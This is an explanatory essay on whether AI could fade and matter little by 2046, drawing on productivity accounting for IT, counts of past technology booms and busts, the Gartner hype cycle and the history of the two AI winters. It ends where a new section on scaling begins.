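# Could AI Fade Like Earlier Technologies? What It Would Take for AI to Matter Little by 2046

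## What fading would mean and how it could be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do things people ordinarily need thought to do, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Most of the excitement since 2022 concerns language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and then produce new text piece by piece. ChatGPT, released by the American company OpenAI in November 2022, made them familiar to the public, and very large investments followed. Many people now expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the steam engine did. Others expect a let-down, and history gives them some support, because many technologies have drawn similar excitement and then mattered far less than their promoters promised.

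Whether AI is "overhyped" is too vague a question to answer, though people often ask it when considering whether AI could fade like earlier technologies and matter little by about 2046. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers from early 2025, covers six separate doubts under that heading: that valuations are unsustainable, that models only get better at passing tests, that basic mistakes will limit their use, that earlier hype cycles ended badly, that the technology is near its limits, and that any large effect is decades off. Some of these doubts could be right even if others are wrong. For example, an investor who thinks the shares cost too much and an engineer who wouldn't trust a model with a bank account will both call AI overhyped, but only one of them may be right.

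### Some basic terms

Developers train a language model by feeding it text and adjusting billions of internal numbers until it gets good at predicting what comes next. Training is a large cost incurred before anyone can use the model, and running the model to answer a question or draft a letter adds a separate cost with every use. Both take computing power, or compute. Much of the progress has come from scaling, which means using more compute and data to train and run models. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser, email or code to carry out a task over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only replies.

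The distinction between training AI models and running them matters when discussing decline, because existing models would keep working even if every developer stopped training new ones tomorrow, as long as somebody paid for the electricity and replaced the chips.

Economists call the technologies that matter most general-purpose technologies. Most of the economy uses them, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions, as electricity did. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) credit Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) as the first to describe information technology (IT) this way. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write that such technologies tend to take hold in stages: capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and only later do productivity and employment shift measurably. They judged in July 2026 that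 the evidence on AI fitted a buildout phase. Whether AI is a general-purpose technology is still an open question, but if it fades, it will not have been one.

### Four things that can fall

Public attention, money, the rate of improvement and actual use can each decline without the others.

Public attention is the easiest thing for a technology to lose. Newspapers stopped treating chess programs and machine translation as news long ago, but millions of people still use both. Share prices and investment can also fall sharply while the technology stays in use. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* cites the railways of the late 19th century and the IT of the dot-com boom, which ruined investors but raised long-run productivity. Improvement can slow while adoption continues. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel,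 2013) found that the performance of Intel's processors rose by roughly 30 per cent a year from 2001 to 2012, well below the pace of the 1990s. American businesses kept adding computers throughout that period. Use can also stay shallow while attention, investment and the rate of improvement are high. Soto and colleagues describe mid-2026 in roughly this way, with capabilities advancing fast, investment booming, and surveys suggesting shallow use even where many firms report having adopted AI.

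Fading here means a lasting fall in a technology's use or importance. A fall in attention or share prices doesn't count as fading, though either might contribute to it. A plateau, in which a technology stays in use for a long time but stops improving much, is harder to classify. AI models that stopped improving in 2027 could stay useful for decades and still matter much less than people had hoped.

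### The AI-Fizzle scenario

*Five Worlds of AI*, published in April 2023 by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes five possible futures. One of them, AI-Fizzle, is a well-known sketch of AI mattering less than expected. Aaronson and Barak took the format from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo on five possible answers to a problem in the theory of computation. They did not assign probabilities to the five futures.

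In the AI-Fizzle scenario, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon, much like nuclear power, which thrilled people at first but decades later had left most of its potential unrealised. AI still has a significant impact, unlike in a "cryptocurrency fizzle". It takes over or improves some fraction of jobs and raises productivity, but the 21st century does not become the century of AI.

Aaronson and Barak suggest that AI could fade because of politics or cost. Many would argue that nuclear power stalled more for social and political reasons than technical ones, and they wonder whether government decisions could make AI fizzle too. Alternatively, if the data and compute that AI needs rise steeply as people demand better and more reliable performance, humans will remain the cheaper and safer choice for most jobs. AI that repays its cost many times over would then stay a couple of decades away, as nuclear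 fusion has.

In the other four worlds AI does not fizzle. Futurama and AI-Dystopia share the same technical assumptions: AI remains a tool, civilisation recognisably continues, and the change is about as large as the industrial or information revolution. The results are mostly good in Futurama, with less poverty and wider access to health care and education. They are bad in AI-Dystopia, with mass surveillance, heavy job losses and a tiny enriched elite. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI no longer needs people to improve and becomes something like a new species. It treats humanity kindly in Singularia and wipes it out in Paperclipalypse.

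So AI-Fizzle and Futurama differ mainly in the size of AI's effects. Some of Futurama's technical details already hold in 2026, including AI that can prove hard theorems. The unsettled difference between the two is how far such abilities change ordinary work and output.

In a comment on Aaronson and Barak's post, Daniel Paleka objected that their scheme sorts futures by how they end and uses one typical story to represent each group, so two worlds that differ by a single person's decision could land in different groups. He concluded that nobody can act on the labels. His objection is strong for AI-Fizzle, which covers both a ban on AI and a cost problem, though a legislature can lift only the ban. Without separating the two, Aaronson and Barak write that regulation is "not terribly important" in AI-Fizzle, which is true if the cause is cost but false if it is politics.

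The label is still useful as the name of an end state, but it needs a firmer standard than theirs, which is disappointment "relative to current expectations". Expectations change, and AI could disappoint the enthusiasts of 2023 and still matter more than the computer. The discussion forum LessWrong has a tighter definition, under which AI's overall effect on civilisation stays smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution.

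### A test for 2046

In the footnote outcome, by about 2046 AI has changed the world less than the computer did, and historians give it a minor place. Both conditions must hold. A technology with two thirds of the computer's effect would meet the first but not the second, since historians would still consider it important.

The computer is a good yardstick because economists have measured its effect on growth fairly carefully. Their method, growth accounting, splits growth into the contributions of different causes. The contribution of a type of equipment is its share of total income multiplied by the growth rate of its stock. According to *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000), the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year in the early 1990s, but hardware earned only 1.4 per cent of income. It therefore added 0.014 × 17, or about a quarter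 of a percentage point, to annual output growth. Equipment makers also add to growth as they learn to produce more and better machines from the same inputs.

Byrne and colleagues added the two contributions together for IT as a whole, meaning hardware, software and communication equipment. Their figures cover American business outside farming:

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | Points from using IT | Points from making IT more efficiently | Total from IT |
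|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.56 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Over the full 38 years, IT's total contribution averages roughly 0.9 points a year, close to half of all growth in output per hour. When compounded, this means an hour's work in 2012 produced about 40 per cent more than it would have without IT, assuming nothing else would have taken its place. The use of hardware alone added at most 0.38 points a year in any of the three periods. The total is the fairer comparison for AI, because AI also combines chips, software and networks.

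This measure is imprecise, though. Oliner and Sichel estimated that the use of computer hardware added about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in the late 1990s, while Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) estimated 0.46. Michael Kiley, whose work Oliner and Sichel discuss, got a negative number because he subtracted the disruption firms suffer while installing new machines. A difference of a tenth of a point would therefore be too small to settle the question in 2046.

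Given that much slack, a workable rule might be that AI avoids the footnote outcome if it adds an average of at least 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2046, about what IT added in its weakest period. It would meet the productivity part of the definition if it added less than 0.3 points. For results in between, the other measures would have to decide. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and many economists already forecast gains on the low side. According to the bank BMO, most private-sector estimates of generative AI's effect on US labour productivity lie between 0.1 and 0.3 points a year. The AI company Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in a high number, estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and cut that to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026. Its original estimate was based on the models available at the time, so it didn't account for changes in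 the technology over the next two decades.

Economic changes will also be hard to attribute to AI. Soto and colleagues point out that the national accounts have no separate line for it. A general rise in productivity is weak evidence of AI's effect by itself. American productivity has run above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that AI adoption explained little of the shift.

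A second measure, the share of working hours in which people use AI, is closer to the plain meaning of fading. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, workers in the United States reported using AI in 6.3 per cent of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026. If the share were still near that level or lower in 2046, AI would look minor compared with computers, which most office work now relies on. But the share could also fall because AI was doing more, since an agent that works through the night takes up nobody's working hours. The measure would therefore have to include work that people hand over entirely.

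The third measure is investment as a share of output. Capital spending by five large technology firms came to about 1.31 per cent of US GDP in 2025, as TechInformed reports, and the asset manager Apollo expected about 2 per cent from the big cloud companies in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Some of this money has nothing to do with AI, and current spending mostly reflects what firms hope to earn. High investment sustained for twenty years would be better evidence of actual returns, because computing equipment loses value so quickly. Oliner and Sichel calculated that a personal computer in 1997 had to earn a gross return of 68 per cent a year: 34 points to cover falling prices, about 30 for depreciation and only 4 as net return. Few owners would keep replacing such equipment for two decades unless it paid.

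Low investment is weaker evidence that a technology has faded. Byrne and colleagues report that production of computers, communication equipment and chips fell by more than 70 per cent as a share of US business output after 2000, largely because manufacturing moved abroad. Computers had hardly faded, so a low investment share in 2046 should count as evidence that AI has faded only if use is low too.

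The historians' half of the definition has no numerical measure, but the breadth of productivity gains across industries can serve as a proxy. If AI is a general-purpose technology, productivity should first grow faster in the industries most exposed to it, and later begin to speed up in the rest. Soto and colleagues, who track this comparison, saw somewhat faster growth in the exposed industries as of mid-2026 but no clear break from earlier trends.

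### Slow change and temporary crashes

Low readings can mislead if they are taken too early. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer revolution was visible everywhere except in the productivity data. He was right about the data, and someone scoring the computer that year might well have judged it unimportant. Within a decade or so, its contribution had doubled. Electrification had also brought its burst of growth only after a long lag. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that periods of high productivity growth usually become obvious only with some hindsight, which is a reason to score AI in 2046 and to be wary of scores given now.

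Growth accounting can help distinguish a slow transformation from a minor change. Oliner and Sichel attributed the computer's weak early contribution to growth to the fact that computers were still a small part of all the equipment that businesses owned. A small contribution is consistent with the early stage of a large change when the stock of a technology is small and growing fast, but it is a much worse sign when the stock is large and has been in use for years. Given how much firms are already spending on AI, a small stock should stop being a good explanation for a small contribution fairly soon. By 2046 ChatGPT will be 24 years old. Less time than that passed between the personal computers of the early 1980s and the productivity surge of the late 1990s.

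A temporary crash could be mistaken for fading. The dot-com collapse of 2000 to 2002 fell in the middle of IT's best period for productivity, and anyone who judged the technology by share prices in 2002 would have badly underestimated it. Averaging over five years or more would smooth out some of the effect of a crash, and hours of use are a steadier guide than spending. If a crash came in 2044, it would be sensible to wait a few years before judging whether AI had faded.

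## How often earlier technology booms ended in decline

A rough way to estimate whether AI will fade is to count how many similar earlier technologies did. Forecasters call this reference-class reasoning, and the set of earlier technologies is the reference class. A family planning a new kitchen will usually guess the final cost better by asking neighbours what theirs cost than by adding up the items on the builder's plan, because the plan leaves out whatever will go wrong. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong or right with AI either, but a count of how earlier technologies turned out includes the effects of the surprises they met.

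How often technology booms ended in decline depends heavily on which technologies we count. AI is a much-promoted invention, its boom requires a lot of heavy construction, and it may be a general-purpose technology. Many much-promoted inventions come to very little. Booms that require heavy construction usually end in large losses for investors, but they often leave something useful behind. General-purpose technologies almost never fade, because economists seldom call a technology that until it has succeeded. A forecaster could therefore use sound history to support either a high or a very low estimate of the chance that AI will fade.

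How often booms appear to end in decline also depends on what researchers count. Share price records are fairly neat and go back two centuries, but records of how much people used a technology are patchy. Most of the available studies therefore count investors' losses, and few follow what happened to the technology afterwards.

### Three counts of technology booms

Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* compares 88 major innovations, only some of which set off speculation. William Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies from the past three centuries, and Warren and Gildea (2026) summarise his findings in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*. Analysts at Deutsche Bank studied 19 technologies from the past 200 years, from railways to semiconductors. The Chinese financial website 中金在线 gives a detailed account of their results in *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* ("Is a big fall in AI shares near?",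 2026).

| Study | Technologies | What it counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb and Kirsch | 88, including 58 from 1850–1970 | Speculative bubbles in share prices | Four conditions make a bubble more likely |
| Warren and Gildea | Nearly 800, with some 200 building booms | Booms that ended in a bust | About three in four did, with a median share-price fall of 58% |
| Deutsche Bank, via 中金在线 | 19 general-purpose technologies | Share returns and falls | Median fall of 67% in cycles with three warning signals |

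Goldfarb and Kirsch studied why some new technologies attract speculation and others don't. They point out that nobody can learn this from the famous bubbles alone, because technologies that never had a bubble may share the same features. So they took major innovations from the academic literature on long economic waves, including some that never excited investors, and read old newspapers to find out what people had expected of each one. Four conditions made a bubble more likely: uncertainty about how anyone would make money from the technology, "pure-play" firms whose fortunes depended on it alone, a persuasive story about its future, and a supply of inexperienced investors.

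Their definitions guarantee part of this result. Economists usually define a bubble as a rise and fall in which prices depart from an asset's underlying value, but nobody knows the underlying value of a new technology. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore call a boom and bust a bubble if novice investors poured in and a recognisable story went with it, so their bubbles always involve novices and stories. The sample is a bigger limitation. It comes from long-wave researchers' lists of innovations that they think changed the economy, and an invention that came to nothing had little chance of being listed. The book can help someone judge whether AI is likely to have a bubble, but it can't show how often hyped technologies fade.

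Gildea's sample is much broader. About 200 of his booms needed a physical buildout, as AI needs data centres, and about three in four of those ended in a bust. The median fall of 58 per cent within three years of the peak applies only to the busts, so the typical boom did somewhat better. In an older study, *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu and colleagues tested a different sample of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and identified bubbles in 73 per cent, nearly the same frequency.

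If Gildea's 200 booms were independent of each other, the true rate would probably lie within about six percentage points of 75 per cent. But one financial crisis can end several booms at once, so the real margin is wider. Hindsight may also push the figure up, because people tend to call a rapid rise in prices a boom only after it has collapsed.

According to Warren and Gildea, AI resembles the past busts in that investors can buy shares in companies devoted purely to it, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction. The main difference is that in past busts companies built ahead of paying demand, whereas Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. But to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent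 a year, to about 2.7 times its present level. AI's current revenue is therefore only weak evidence that it will escape the usual pattern.

The Deutsche Bank analysts looked for five signs that a rally around a new technology had peaked, and found three of them in AI. Shares in the leading companies had doubled within two years. They had beaten the rest of the market by at least 50 per cent over the same period. The ratio of share prices to average past earnings was more than 1.5 times its 20-year average. The two missing signs were a widening lead for the largest AI companies over smaller ones and a doubling in the number of leading AI shares within three years.

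In earlier cycles with three signs, the median fall from peak to trough was 67 per cent. This is hard to compare with Gildea's 58 per cent, which covers only the first three years after the peak. The 67 per cent figure may also reflect just a few cases, because the bank studied only 19 technologies. AI is also unusual within that group. According to 中金在线, AI companies account for about 30 per cent of the combined value of the 100 largest American companies, down from 37 per cent in 2025. Only the railways had a larger share, at nearly 80 per cent, in a far less developed and diverse economy.

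The peak date that the bank's figures imply for AI depends on which event counts as its launch. Shares tied to earlier information technologies typically did best against the wider market about 5.4 years after launch, then lost half of that relative gain between the fifth year and the tenth. If AI's launch was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the typical peak would come in spring 2028. If it was June 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, the peak would have come in November 2022, the month the boom began.

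Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, quotes the analysts as writing that history does not necessarily point to an imminent slump. In earlier cycles, a recession or a shortage of funding usually turned an ordinary sell-off into a wave of failures, and the analysts thought both were unlikely in the near future. They also saw hardly any of the bankruptcies and forced mergers that accompanied past collapses.

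### What happened to the technologies

In February 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, the online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, 35 per cent more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. Its sales for all of 1999 were $30 million, an amount Toys "R" Us took in a single day. eToys closed in March 2001. The Nasdaq share index lost nearly 77 per cent of its value between March 2000 and September 2002 and, as Goldfarb and Kirsch note, did not recover after inflation until January 2018. The crash would count among the worst technology busts, but buying toys online still became ordinary, as eToys had expected.

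The two busts that Warren and Gildea name, British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, also ended differently for the technologies. Bicycles kept getting cheaper and became everyday transport for millions of workers. In the United States, existing nuclear reactors kept running but orders for new ones dried up. Both busts count equally towards the three in four. To measure fading, a researcher would have to check how many people still used the technology perhaps 20 years after each of the roughly 150 busts, and how much it mattered to them.

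Shareholders as a group have done much better than the buyers of new technology shares. According to *capital market assumptions april 2026* (2026), from the asset manager Ninety One, American shares as a whole earned close to their long-run average of 8 to 10 per cent a year, before adjusting for inflation, over entire technological transitions. Returns were higher during early adoption and lower once the technology had matured. The market includes firms that use a technology as well as firms that sell it, so its average return can hold up even when the sellers lose heavily.

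The Deutsche Bank analysts similarly thought AI might be at an early stage as a technology but a late one as an investment. They saw no historical reason to think that an ageing share rally means the technology will fail to raise productivity.

### The Gartner hype cycle

Many managers know a different account of how technologies rise and fall, the "hype cycle", which the research firm Gartner has charted since 1995. The charts plot people's expectations of a technology over time. A breakthrough, or "innovation trigger", draws attention and raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". Early users are then disappointed, and expectations fall into a "trough of disillusionment". Some firms gradually work out what the technology is good for, on the "slope of enlightenment", until it settles into ordinary use on the "plateau of productivity". Gartner's 2025 AI chart placed generative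 AI, which produces text and images, in the trough and AI agents at the peak.

The trough on Gartner's curve is poor evidence both for sceptics who see it as a bad sign for AI and for enthusiasts who expect the recovery that comes next on the curve. The vertical axis shows expectations, so a technology in the trough may still be gaining users. Gartner's analysts also place each technology by judgement, and the result depends on how they divide up the field. In 2025 they placed agents a full stage behind generative AI, even though agents run on the same language models as much of generative AI.

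Gartner's past charts give little support to the idea that technologies go through the stages in order. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture investor Michael Mullany, reviews the charts from 2000 onwards. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year, though this doesn't prove that they died, because Gartner may have renamed them or lost interest. Only a handful moved along the curve roughly as Gartner draws it, so the model is not much use for forecasting.

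*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement and then despondency before reaching wide use. Many others spread without any slump. Of the technologies that did slump, about six in ten never recovered.

That last figure is the closest this literature comes to a direct count of how often technologies fade. It would give generative AI a 60 per cent chance of never recovering, but this is probably a good deal too high, because a technology can fall into the trough before many people have found a regular use for it, as the metaverse did. By mid-2026, American workers already reported using AI in about 6 per cent of their working hours. A fairer comparison would include only technologies that had reached a similar level of use before the disappointment set in.

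### Problems with counting

Famous cases distort most informal comparisons. People remember supersonic airliners and 3D television because they failed in public, and electricity and the internet because they succeeded on a large scale. People forget inventions that drew a few excited articles and then vanished, as well as dull successes such as better ball bearings. Systematic lists reduce this bias, but researchers still depend on surviving records. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no comprehensive database of share prices for the early years of the telephone and steel industries, and had to piece some indices together from original sources. Any count is likely to miss technologies that never had listed companies or much press coverage.

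A harder problem is that a technology's class often becomes clear only afterwards. In the 1950s, many people would have put nuclear power in the same class as electricity. For AI, the choice of class affects the forecast more than any of the counts do. Suppose, for illustration, that a general-purpose technology has a 2 per cent chance of fading and any other much-promoted technology has a 60 per cent chance. If someone is 90 per cent sure that AI is a general-purpose technology, the chance that it fades is about 8 per cent (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60). If they are only 50 per cent sure, it is 31 per cent. Two people could agree on all of the history and still make very different forecasts because they disagree about what kind of technology AI is. Settling that takes evidence about AI itself, such as whether it keeps improving and whether people can rely on it.

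Even so, the counts suggest that a sharp fall in AI shares at some point is more likely than not. Three in four is a reasonable starting estimate, though it might be sensible to lower it a little because AI already has paying customers and hindsight probably inflates the figure.

AI is also unlikely to disappear, although the evidence for this is a set of familiar cases and not a systematic count. Widely used technologies do sometimes vanish, usually because something better took over the same job, as the telephone and email took over from the telegraph, or because governments banned a harmful product, as they did with leaded petrol. If a better kind of software replaced today's language models, most people would probably still call it AI. But AI could survive and still matter little. The bicycle has outlasted the bust of the 1890s by more than a century, yet it has changed the world much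 less than the computer has.

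## The two periods when AI research lost its funding

In its roughly 70 years, AI research has gone through two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. Historians usually date the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 into the 1990s or later. These are closer precedents than bicycles or nuclear reactors because the researchers had many of today's aims, such as translation, speech recognition and general problem-solving. But their methods had little in common with today's, so the precedents are mainly useful for showing how a decline in AI starts.

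### The 1970s: promises, two reports and the cuts

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh describes how early AI research was funded. Most of the money came from the American military. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and it gave most of that to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or fixed deliverables. The researchers had almost nothing to sell, so they depended on persuading sponsors that a spectacular success was close. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years".

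Machine translation was the first area to lose its funding. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences with a 250-word vocabulary, and government agencies paid for a decade of further work. The agencies set up a committee, ALPAC, to check on progress, and it reported in 1966. Its reasoning, which Hutchins (1996) describes in *ALPAC*, was mostly about costs. The US Air Force's translation centre took 109 days to translate a document with its machine system, largely because people had to correct the output, while outside translators took at least 65 days. Readers needed about twice as long for uncorrected machine output as for a good human translation, so it was cheaper to pay a translator once a document had more than 20 readers. Translators were also plentiful. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about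 300 in a typical month.

ALPAC put the cost of the research at $20 million over ten years, though Hutchins thinks only $12–13 million went to translation research in the United States. He also criticises the committee for ignoring what businesses might need, and for comparing the output of general-purpose systems with the hand-picked sentences of 1954. But he agrees the translations were poor. Substantial federal funding stopped for about 20 years.

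In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI as an outsider, which took him about two months. The resulting *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) said that automation for specific jobs and computer models of the brain had both made respectable progress, although less than people had hoped. Lighthill saw little case for work meant to join the two into a single science of AI, such as building robots that stacked blocks on a table.

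Lighthill named one general cause of the disappointments, the "combinatorial explosion". Many AI programs of the time solved problems by trying out sequences of steps. If there are 10 options at each step, a plan of 5 steps has 100,000 possible versions, and a plan of 10 steps has 10 billion. A computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead in the same time, so better hardware hardly helps. The programs had looked impressive on toy problems because toy problems have few options. They did well on real problems only when programmers had built in a lot of detailed human knowledge about the subject, which the programs used to choose which options to try. Lighthill's example of success was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. But a program like that was no use for anything else, and AI's main attraction had been the hope of a general method.

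The Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy replied in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. That was true, but they hadn't solved it.

The report was less independent than it appeared. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council steered Lighthill before he started. Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. If so, the technical argument mattered partly because it suited a funder that already had doubts. Because British AI research had one main funder, those doubts were enough to set back the whole field, and research continued at only a few universities.

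American funding fell for other reasons as well. In 1973 Congress, worried about the military's influence on universities, barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military use. The next year the agency cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University. The agency had hoped for a system that could take spoken commands from a pilot, but the researchers had built one that understood words only in a particular order. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether Lighthill's report had much to do with the American cuts.

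He also doubts that the 1970s winter happened at all. Membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, during what were supposedly the worst years. This is good evidence that interest in AI kept growing, but weaker evidence about funding, since joining a society costs very little. Most likely, a few famous laboratories lost a lot of funding while the field around them expanded, which only half meets the definition of a winter used here.

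### The 1980s: expert systems and their upkeep

Researchers revived AI by building on the kind of program Lighthill had praised. Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group had written Dendral, argued that a program needed knowledge more than clever reasoning. His group and others developed expert systems, which imitate a specialist in one narrow subject.

An expert system has two parts. One is a list of if-then rules, such as "if the order includes more disk drives than the cabinet can hold, then add a second cabinet". The other is an inference engine, a program that finds rules whose "if" part matches the case, applies them, and repeats this with the new facts until it reaches an answer. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed a human expert, wrote the rules and ran test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that led to it and asked the expert what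 to change.

The showpiece was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders for computers into complete lists of parts for the factory. It began with 480 rules. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that XCON cut months from delivery times, and that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with it and a related system. By 1985 companies around the world were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI, most of it on in-house departments.

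Governments joined in because they feared each other's progress. Japan set aside $850 million in 1981 for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could converse, translate and reason. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television sets and motorcycles. In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years, and promised Congress military uses such as self-driving vehicles.

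The rules were expensive to maintain. Every new product or change in practice required new rules, which could conflict with old ones. Even 480 rules form about 115,000 pairs, and although the rules in most pairs never affect each other, somebody has to know which ones do. The systems could not learn from their mistakes, so people had to make every correction by hand. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost the company $100,000 a year, which is a guess, upkeep came to about $6 million a year. That would be a small share of the savings if DEC saved $40 million a year, but some accounts give $40 million as the total over six years. In that case DEC saved less than $7 million a year, and upkeep would have used up most of it. Most companies had less to gain than DEC, and specialists were scarce and well paid.

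Expert systems also failed badly outside their subject. A program with rules about blood infections could not detect that a patient's problem was a broken leg, and unusual cases could produce absurd answers. Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to solve this by adding rules for everyday knowledge, which Lenat expected to take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc grew to 30 million rules but did not acquire the general understanding he had hoped for.

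The collapse began with hardware. Many American AI programs were written in a language called Lisp, and several firms sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. By 1987, cheaper ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp well, and a market worth half a billion dollars disappeared within about a year. Most of the specialist firms had failed by the early 1990s.

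Government funding fell at about the same time. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987, and a new head of its computing office, who dismissed expert systems as "clever programming", cut AI funding deeply. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without meeting its main goals. At a conference in 1984, Yale professor Drew McDermott had described almost exactly this outcome as a worst case, including researchers renaming their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence", but said it was unlikely.

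### How long the winters lasted and what survived

The length of a winter depends on whose money or interest one counts.

| What declined | Start | Approximate length | What brought it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government funding for machine translation | 1966 | 20 years | New translation methods in the 1980s |
| British funding for AI | 1973 | Almost 10 years | Alvey, a £350 million programme set up in response to Japan |
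| DARPA's funding for AI | 1974 | 9 years | Expert systems and fear of Japan |
| Funding and general interest after expert systems | 1987 | 6 to more than 20 years | Programs that learn from data |

The last row has the widest range, with some histories ending that winter in 1993 and others in 2000. Haigh gives a longer estimate of two decades in Communications of the ACM. He supports it with a count of words in English books, which shows that by 2010 writers mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and that the rate was still falling. However, mentions measure attention, and the renaming that McDermott foresaw would reduce them even if the work continued. The decline was also not worldwide, as South Korean funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

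A good deal of work survived both funding cuts. Georgetown's translation system stayed in service at an American nuclear laboratory and a European one after the ALPAC report. In *Machine Translation*, Hutchins dates the revival of research to the 1980s, when researchers took up new approaches. Some of the work DARPA funded in the 1980s also proved useful, including speech recognition and a planning system that the US military used in the Gulf War. Carnegie Mellon's research on self-driving vehicles became a foundation for later vehicles.

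Neural networks, which leading AI researchers had dismissed, were the most important method to survive the funding cuts. These programs, the kind behind today's language models, learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Interest in them revived in the 1980s, but researchers mostly pursued them under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with about half as many errors as the runner-up, and large-scale funding returned. The method that eventually succeeded had therefore existed throughout the second winter, but it took about 25 years to gain wide acceptance.

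### Would the same causes work in 2026?

In both AI winters, the field had few long-term paying users, a handful of public funders, and a leading method with one limit that an outsider could identify. In the 1970s that limit was the number of possibilities a program had to search, and in the 1980s it was the labour of writing and maintaining rules.

AI has far more users now. 张's *人工智能70年* ("70 years of artificial intelligence") summarises a 2026 Deutsche Bank report which found that consumers had taken up generative AI faster than the internet or the personal computer. AI companies also have large and fast-growing revenues. But fewer than half of American employees used AI in their jobs, and on average it saved them only about 2 per cent of their working time. A cut in public research grants would have little effect on these users, but many could probably manage without AI if they had to.

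The funders are still few, but they are now mostly companies. Five large technology firms invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, or 1.3 per cent of American GDP. Adjusted for inflation, they spent as much every two or three days as the Strategic Computing Initiative cost in ten years, although not all of their spending was on AI. No single committee could stop this the way ALPAC stopped translation research, and rival firms have a reason to keep going when one of them pulls out. They could still all cut back together if investors lost confidence.

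It is harder to name one limit for today's methods. Lighthill thought that computers had no prospect of reading handwriting and that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Computers now do both routinely, and AI can also prove hard theorems. The nearest equivalent to his combinatorial explosion would be a point where more compute and data stopped producing better models. Another method might then take over. The Deutsche Bank report mentions "world models", which learn to predict how an environment behaves, as a possible successor. But the wait for neural networks was long, so we shouldn't assume that a replacement would arrive quickly.

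Sceptics can fairly reply that strong demand may also vanish, as it did for the makers of Lisp machines. Companies and laboratories had paid high prices for the machines, but most of the sales disappeared within about a year because customers found a cheaper way to run the same programs. Today's leading AI developers could lose their business in the same way if cheap models became good enough for most work, even if people used AI more than ever.

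The customers for expert systems are a more worrying precedent, because many of them gave up on the technology itself when it cost more to maintain than it saved. Haigh contrasts them with the buyers of relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Databases came out of research laboratories and start-ups at about the same time, but became standard equipment in business. Few companies kept their expert systems, partly because they struggled to build the skills the systems required. A chatbot is easier to adopt than either, since anyone can type a request in plain English. But rebuilding a company's operations around AI takes years, as 张 notes, and if that work turns out to need permanent specialist staff, some firms may decide it isn't worth the money, as firms did around 1990.

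## What would happen if scaling stopped working

Faster computers hardly helped the AI programs of the 1970s, but developers have improved language models fairly predictably by using more compute and data. The most obvious way for AI to stall is therefore for scaling to fail. Scaling could fail because extra compute stops producing much better models, or because developers can't get enough compute.

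### How much ten times more compute buys

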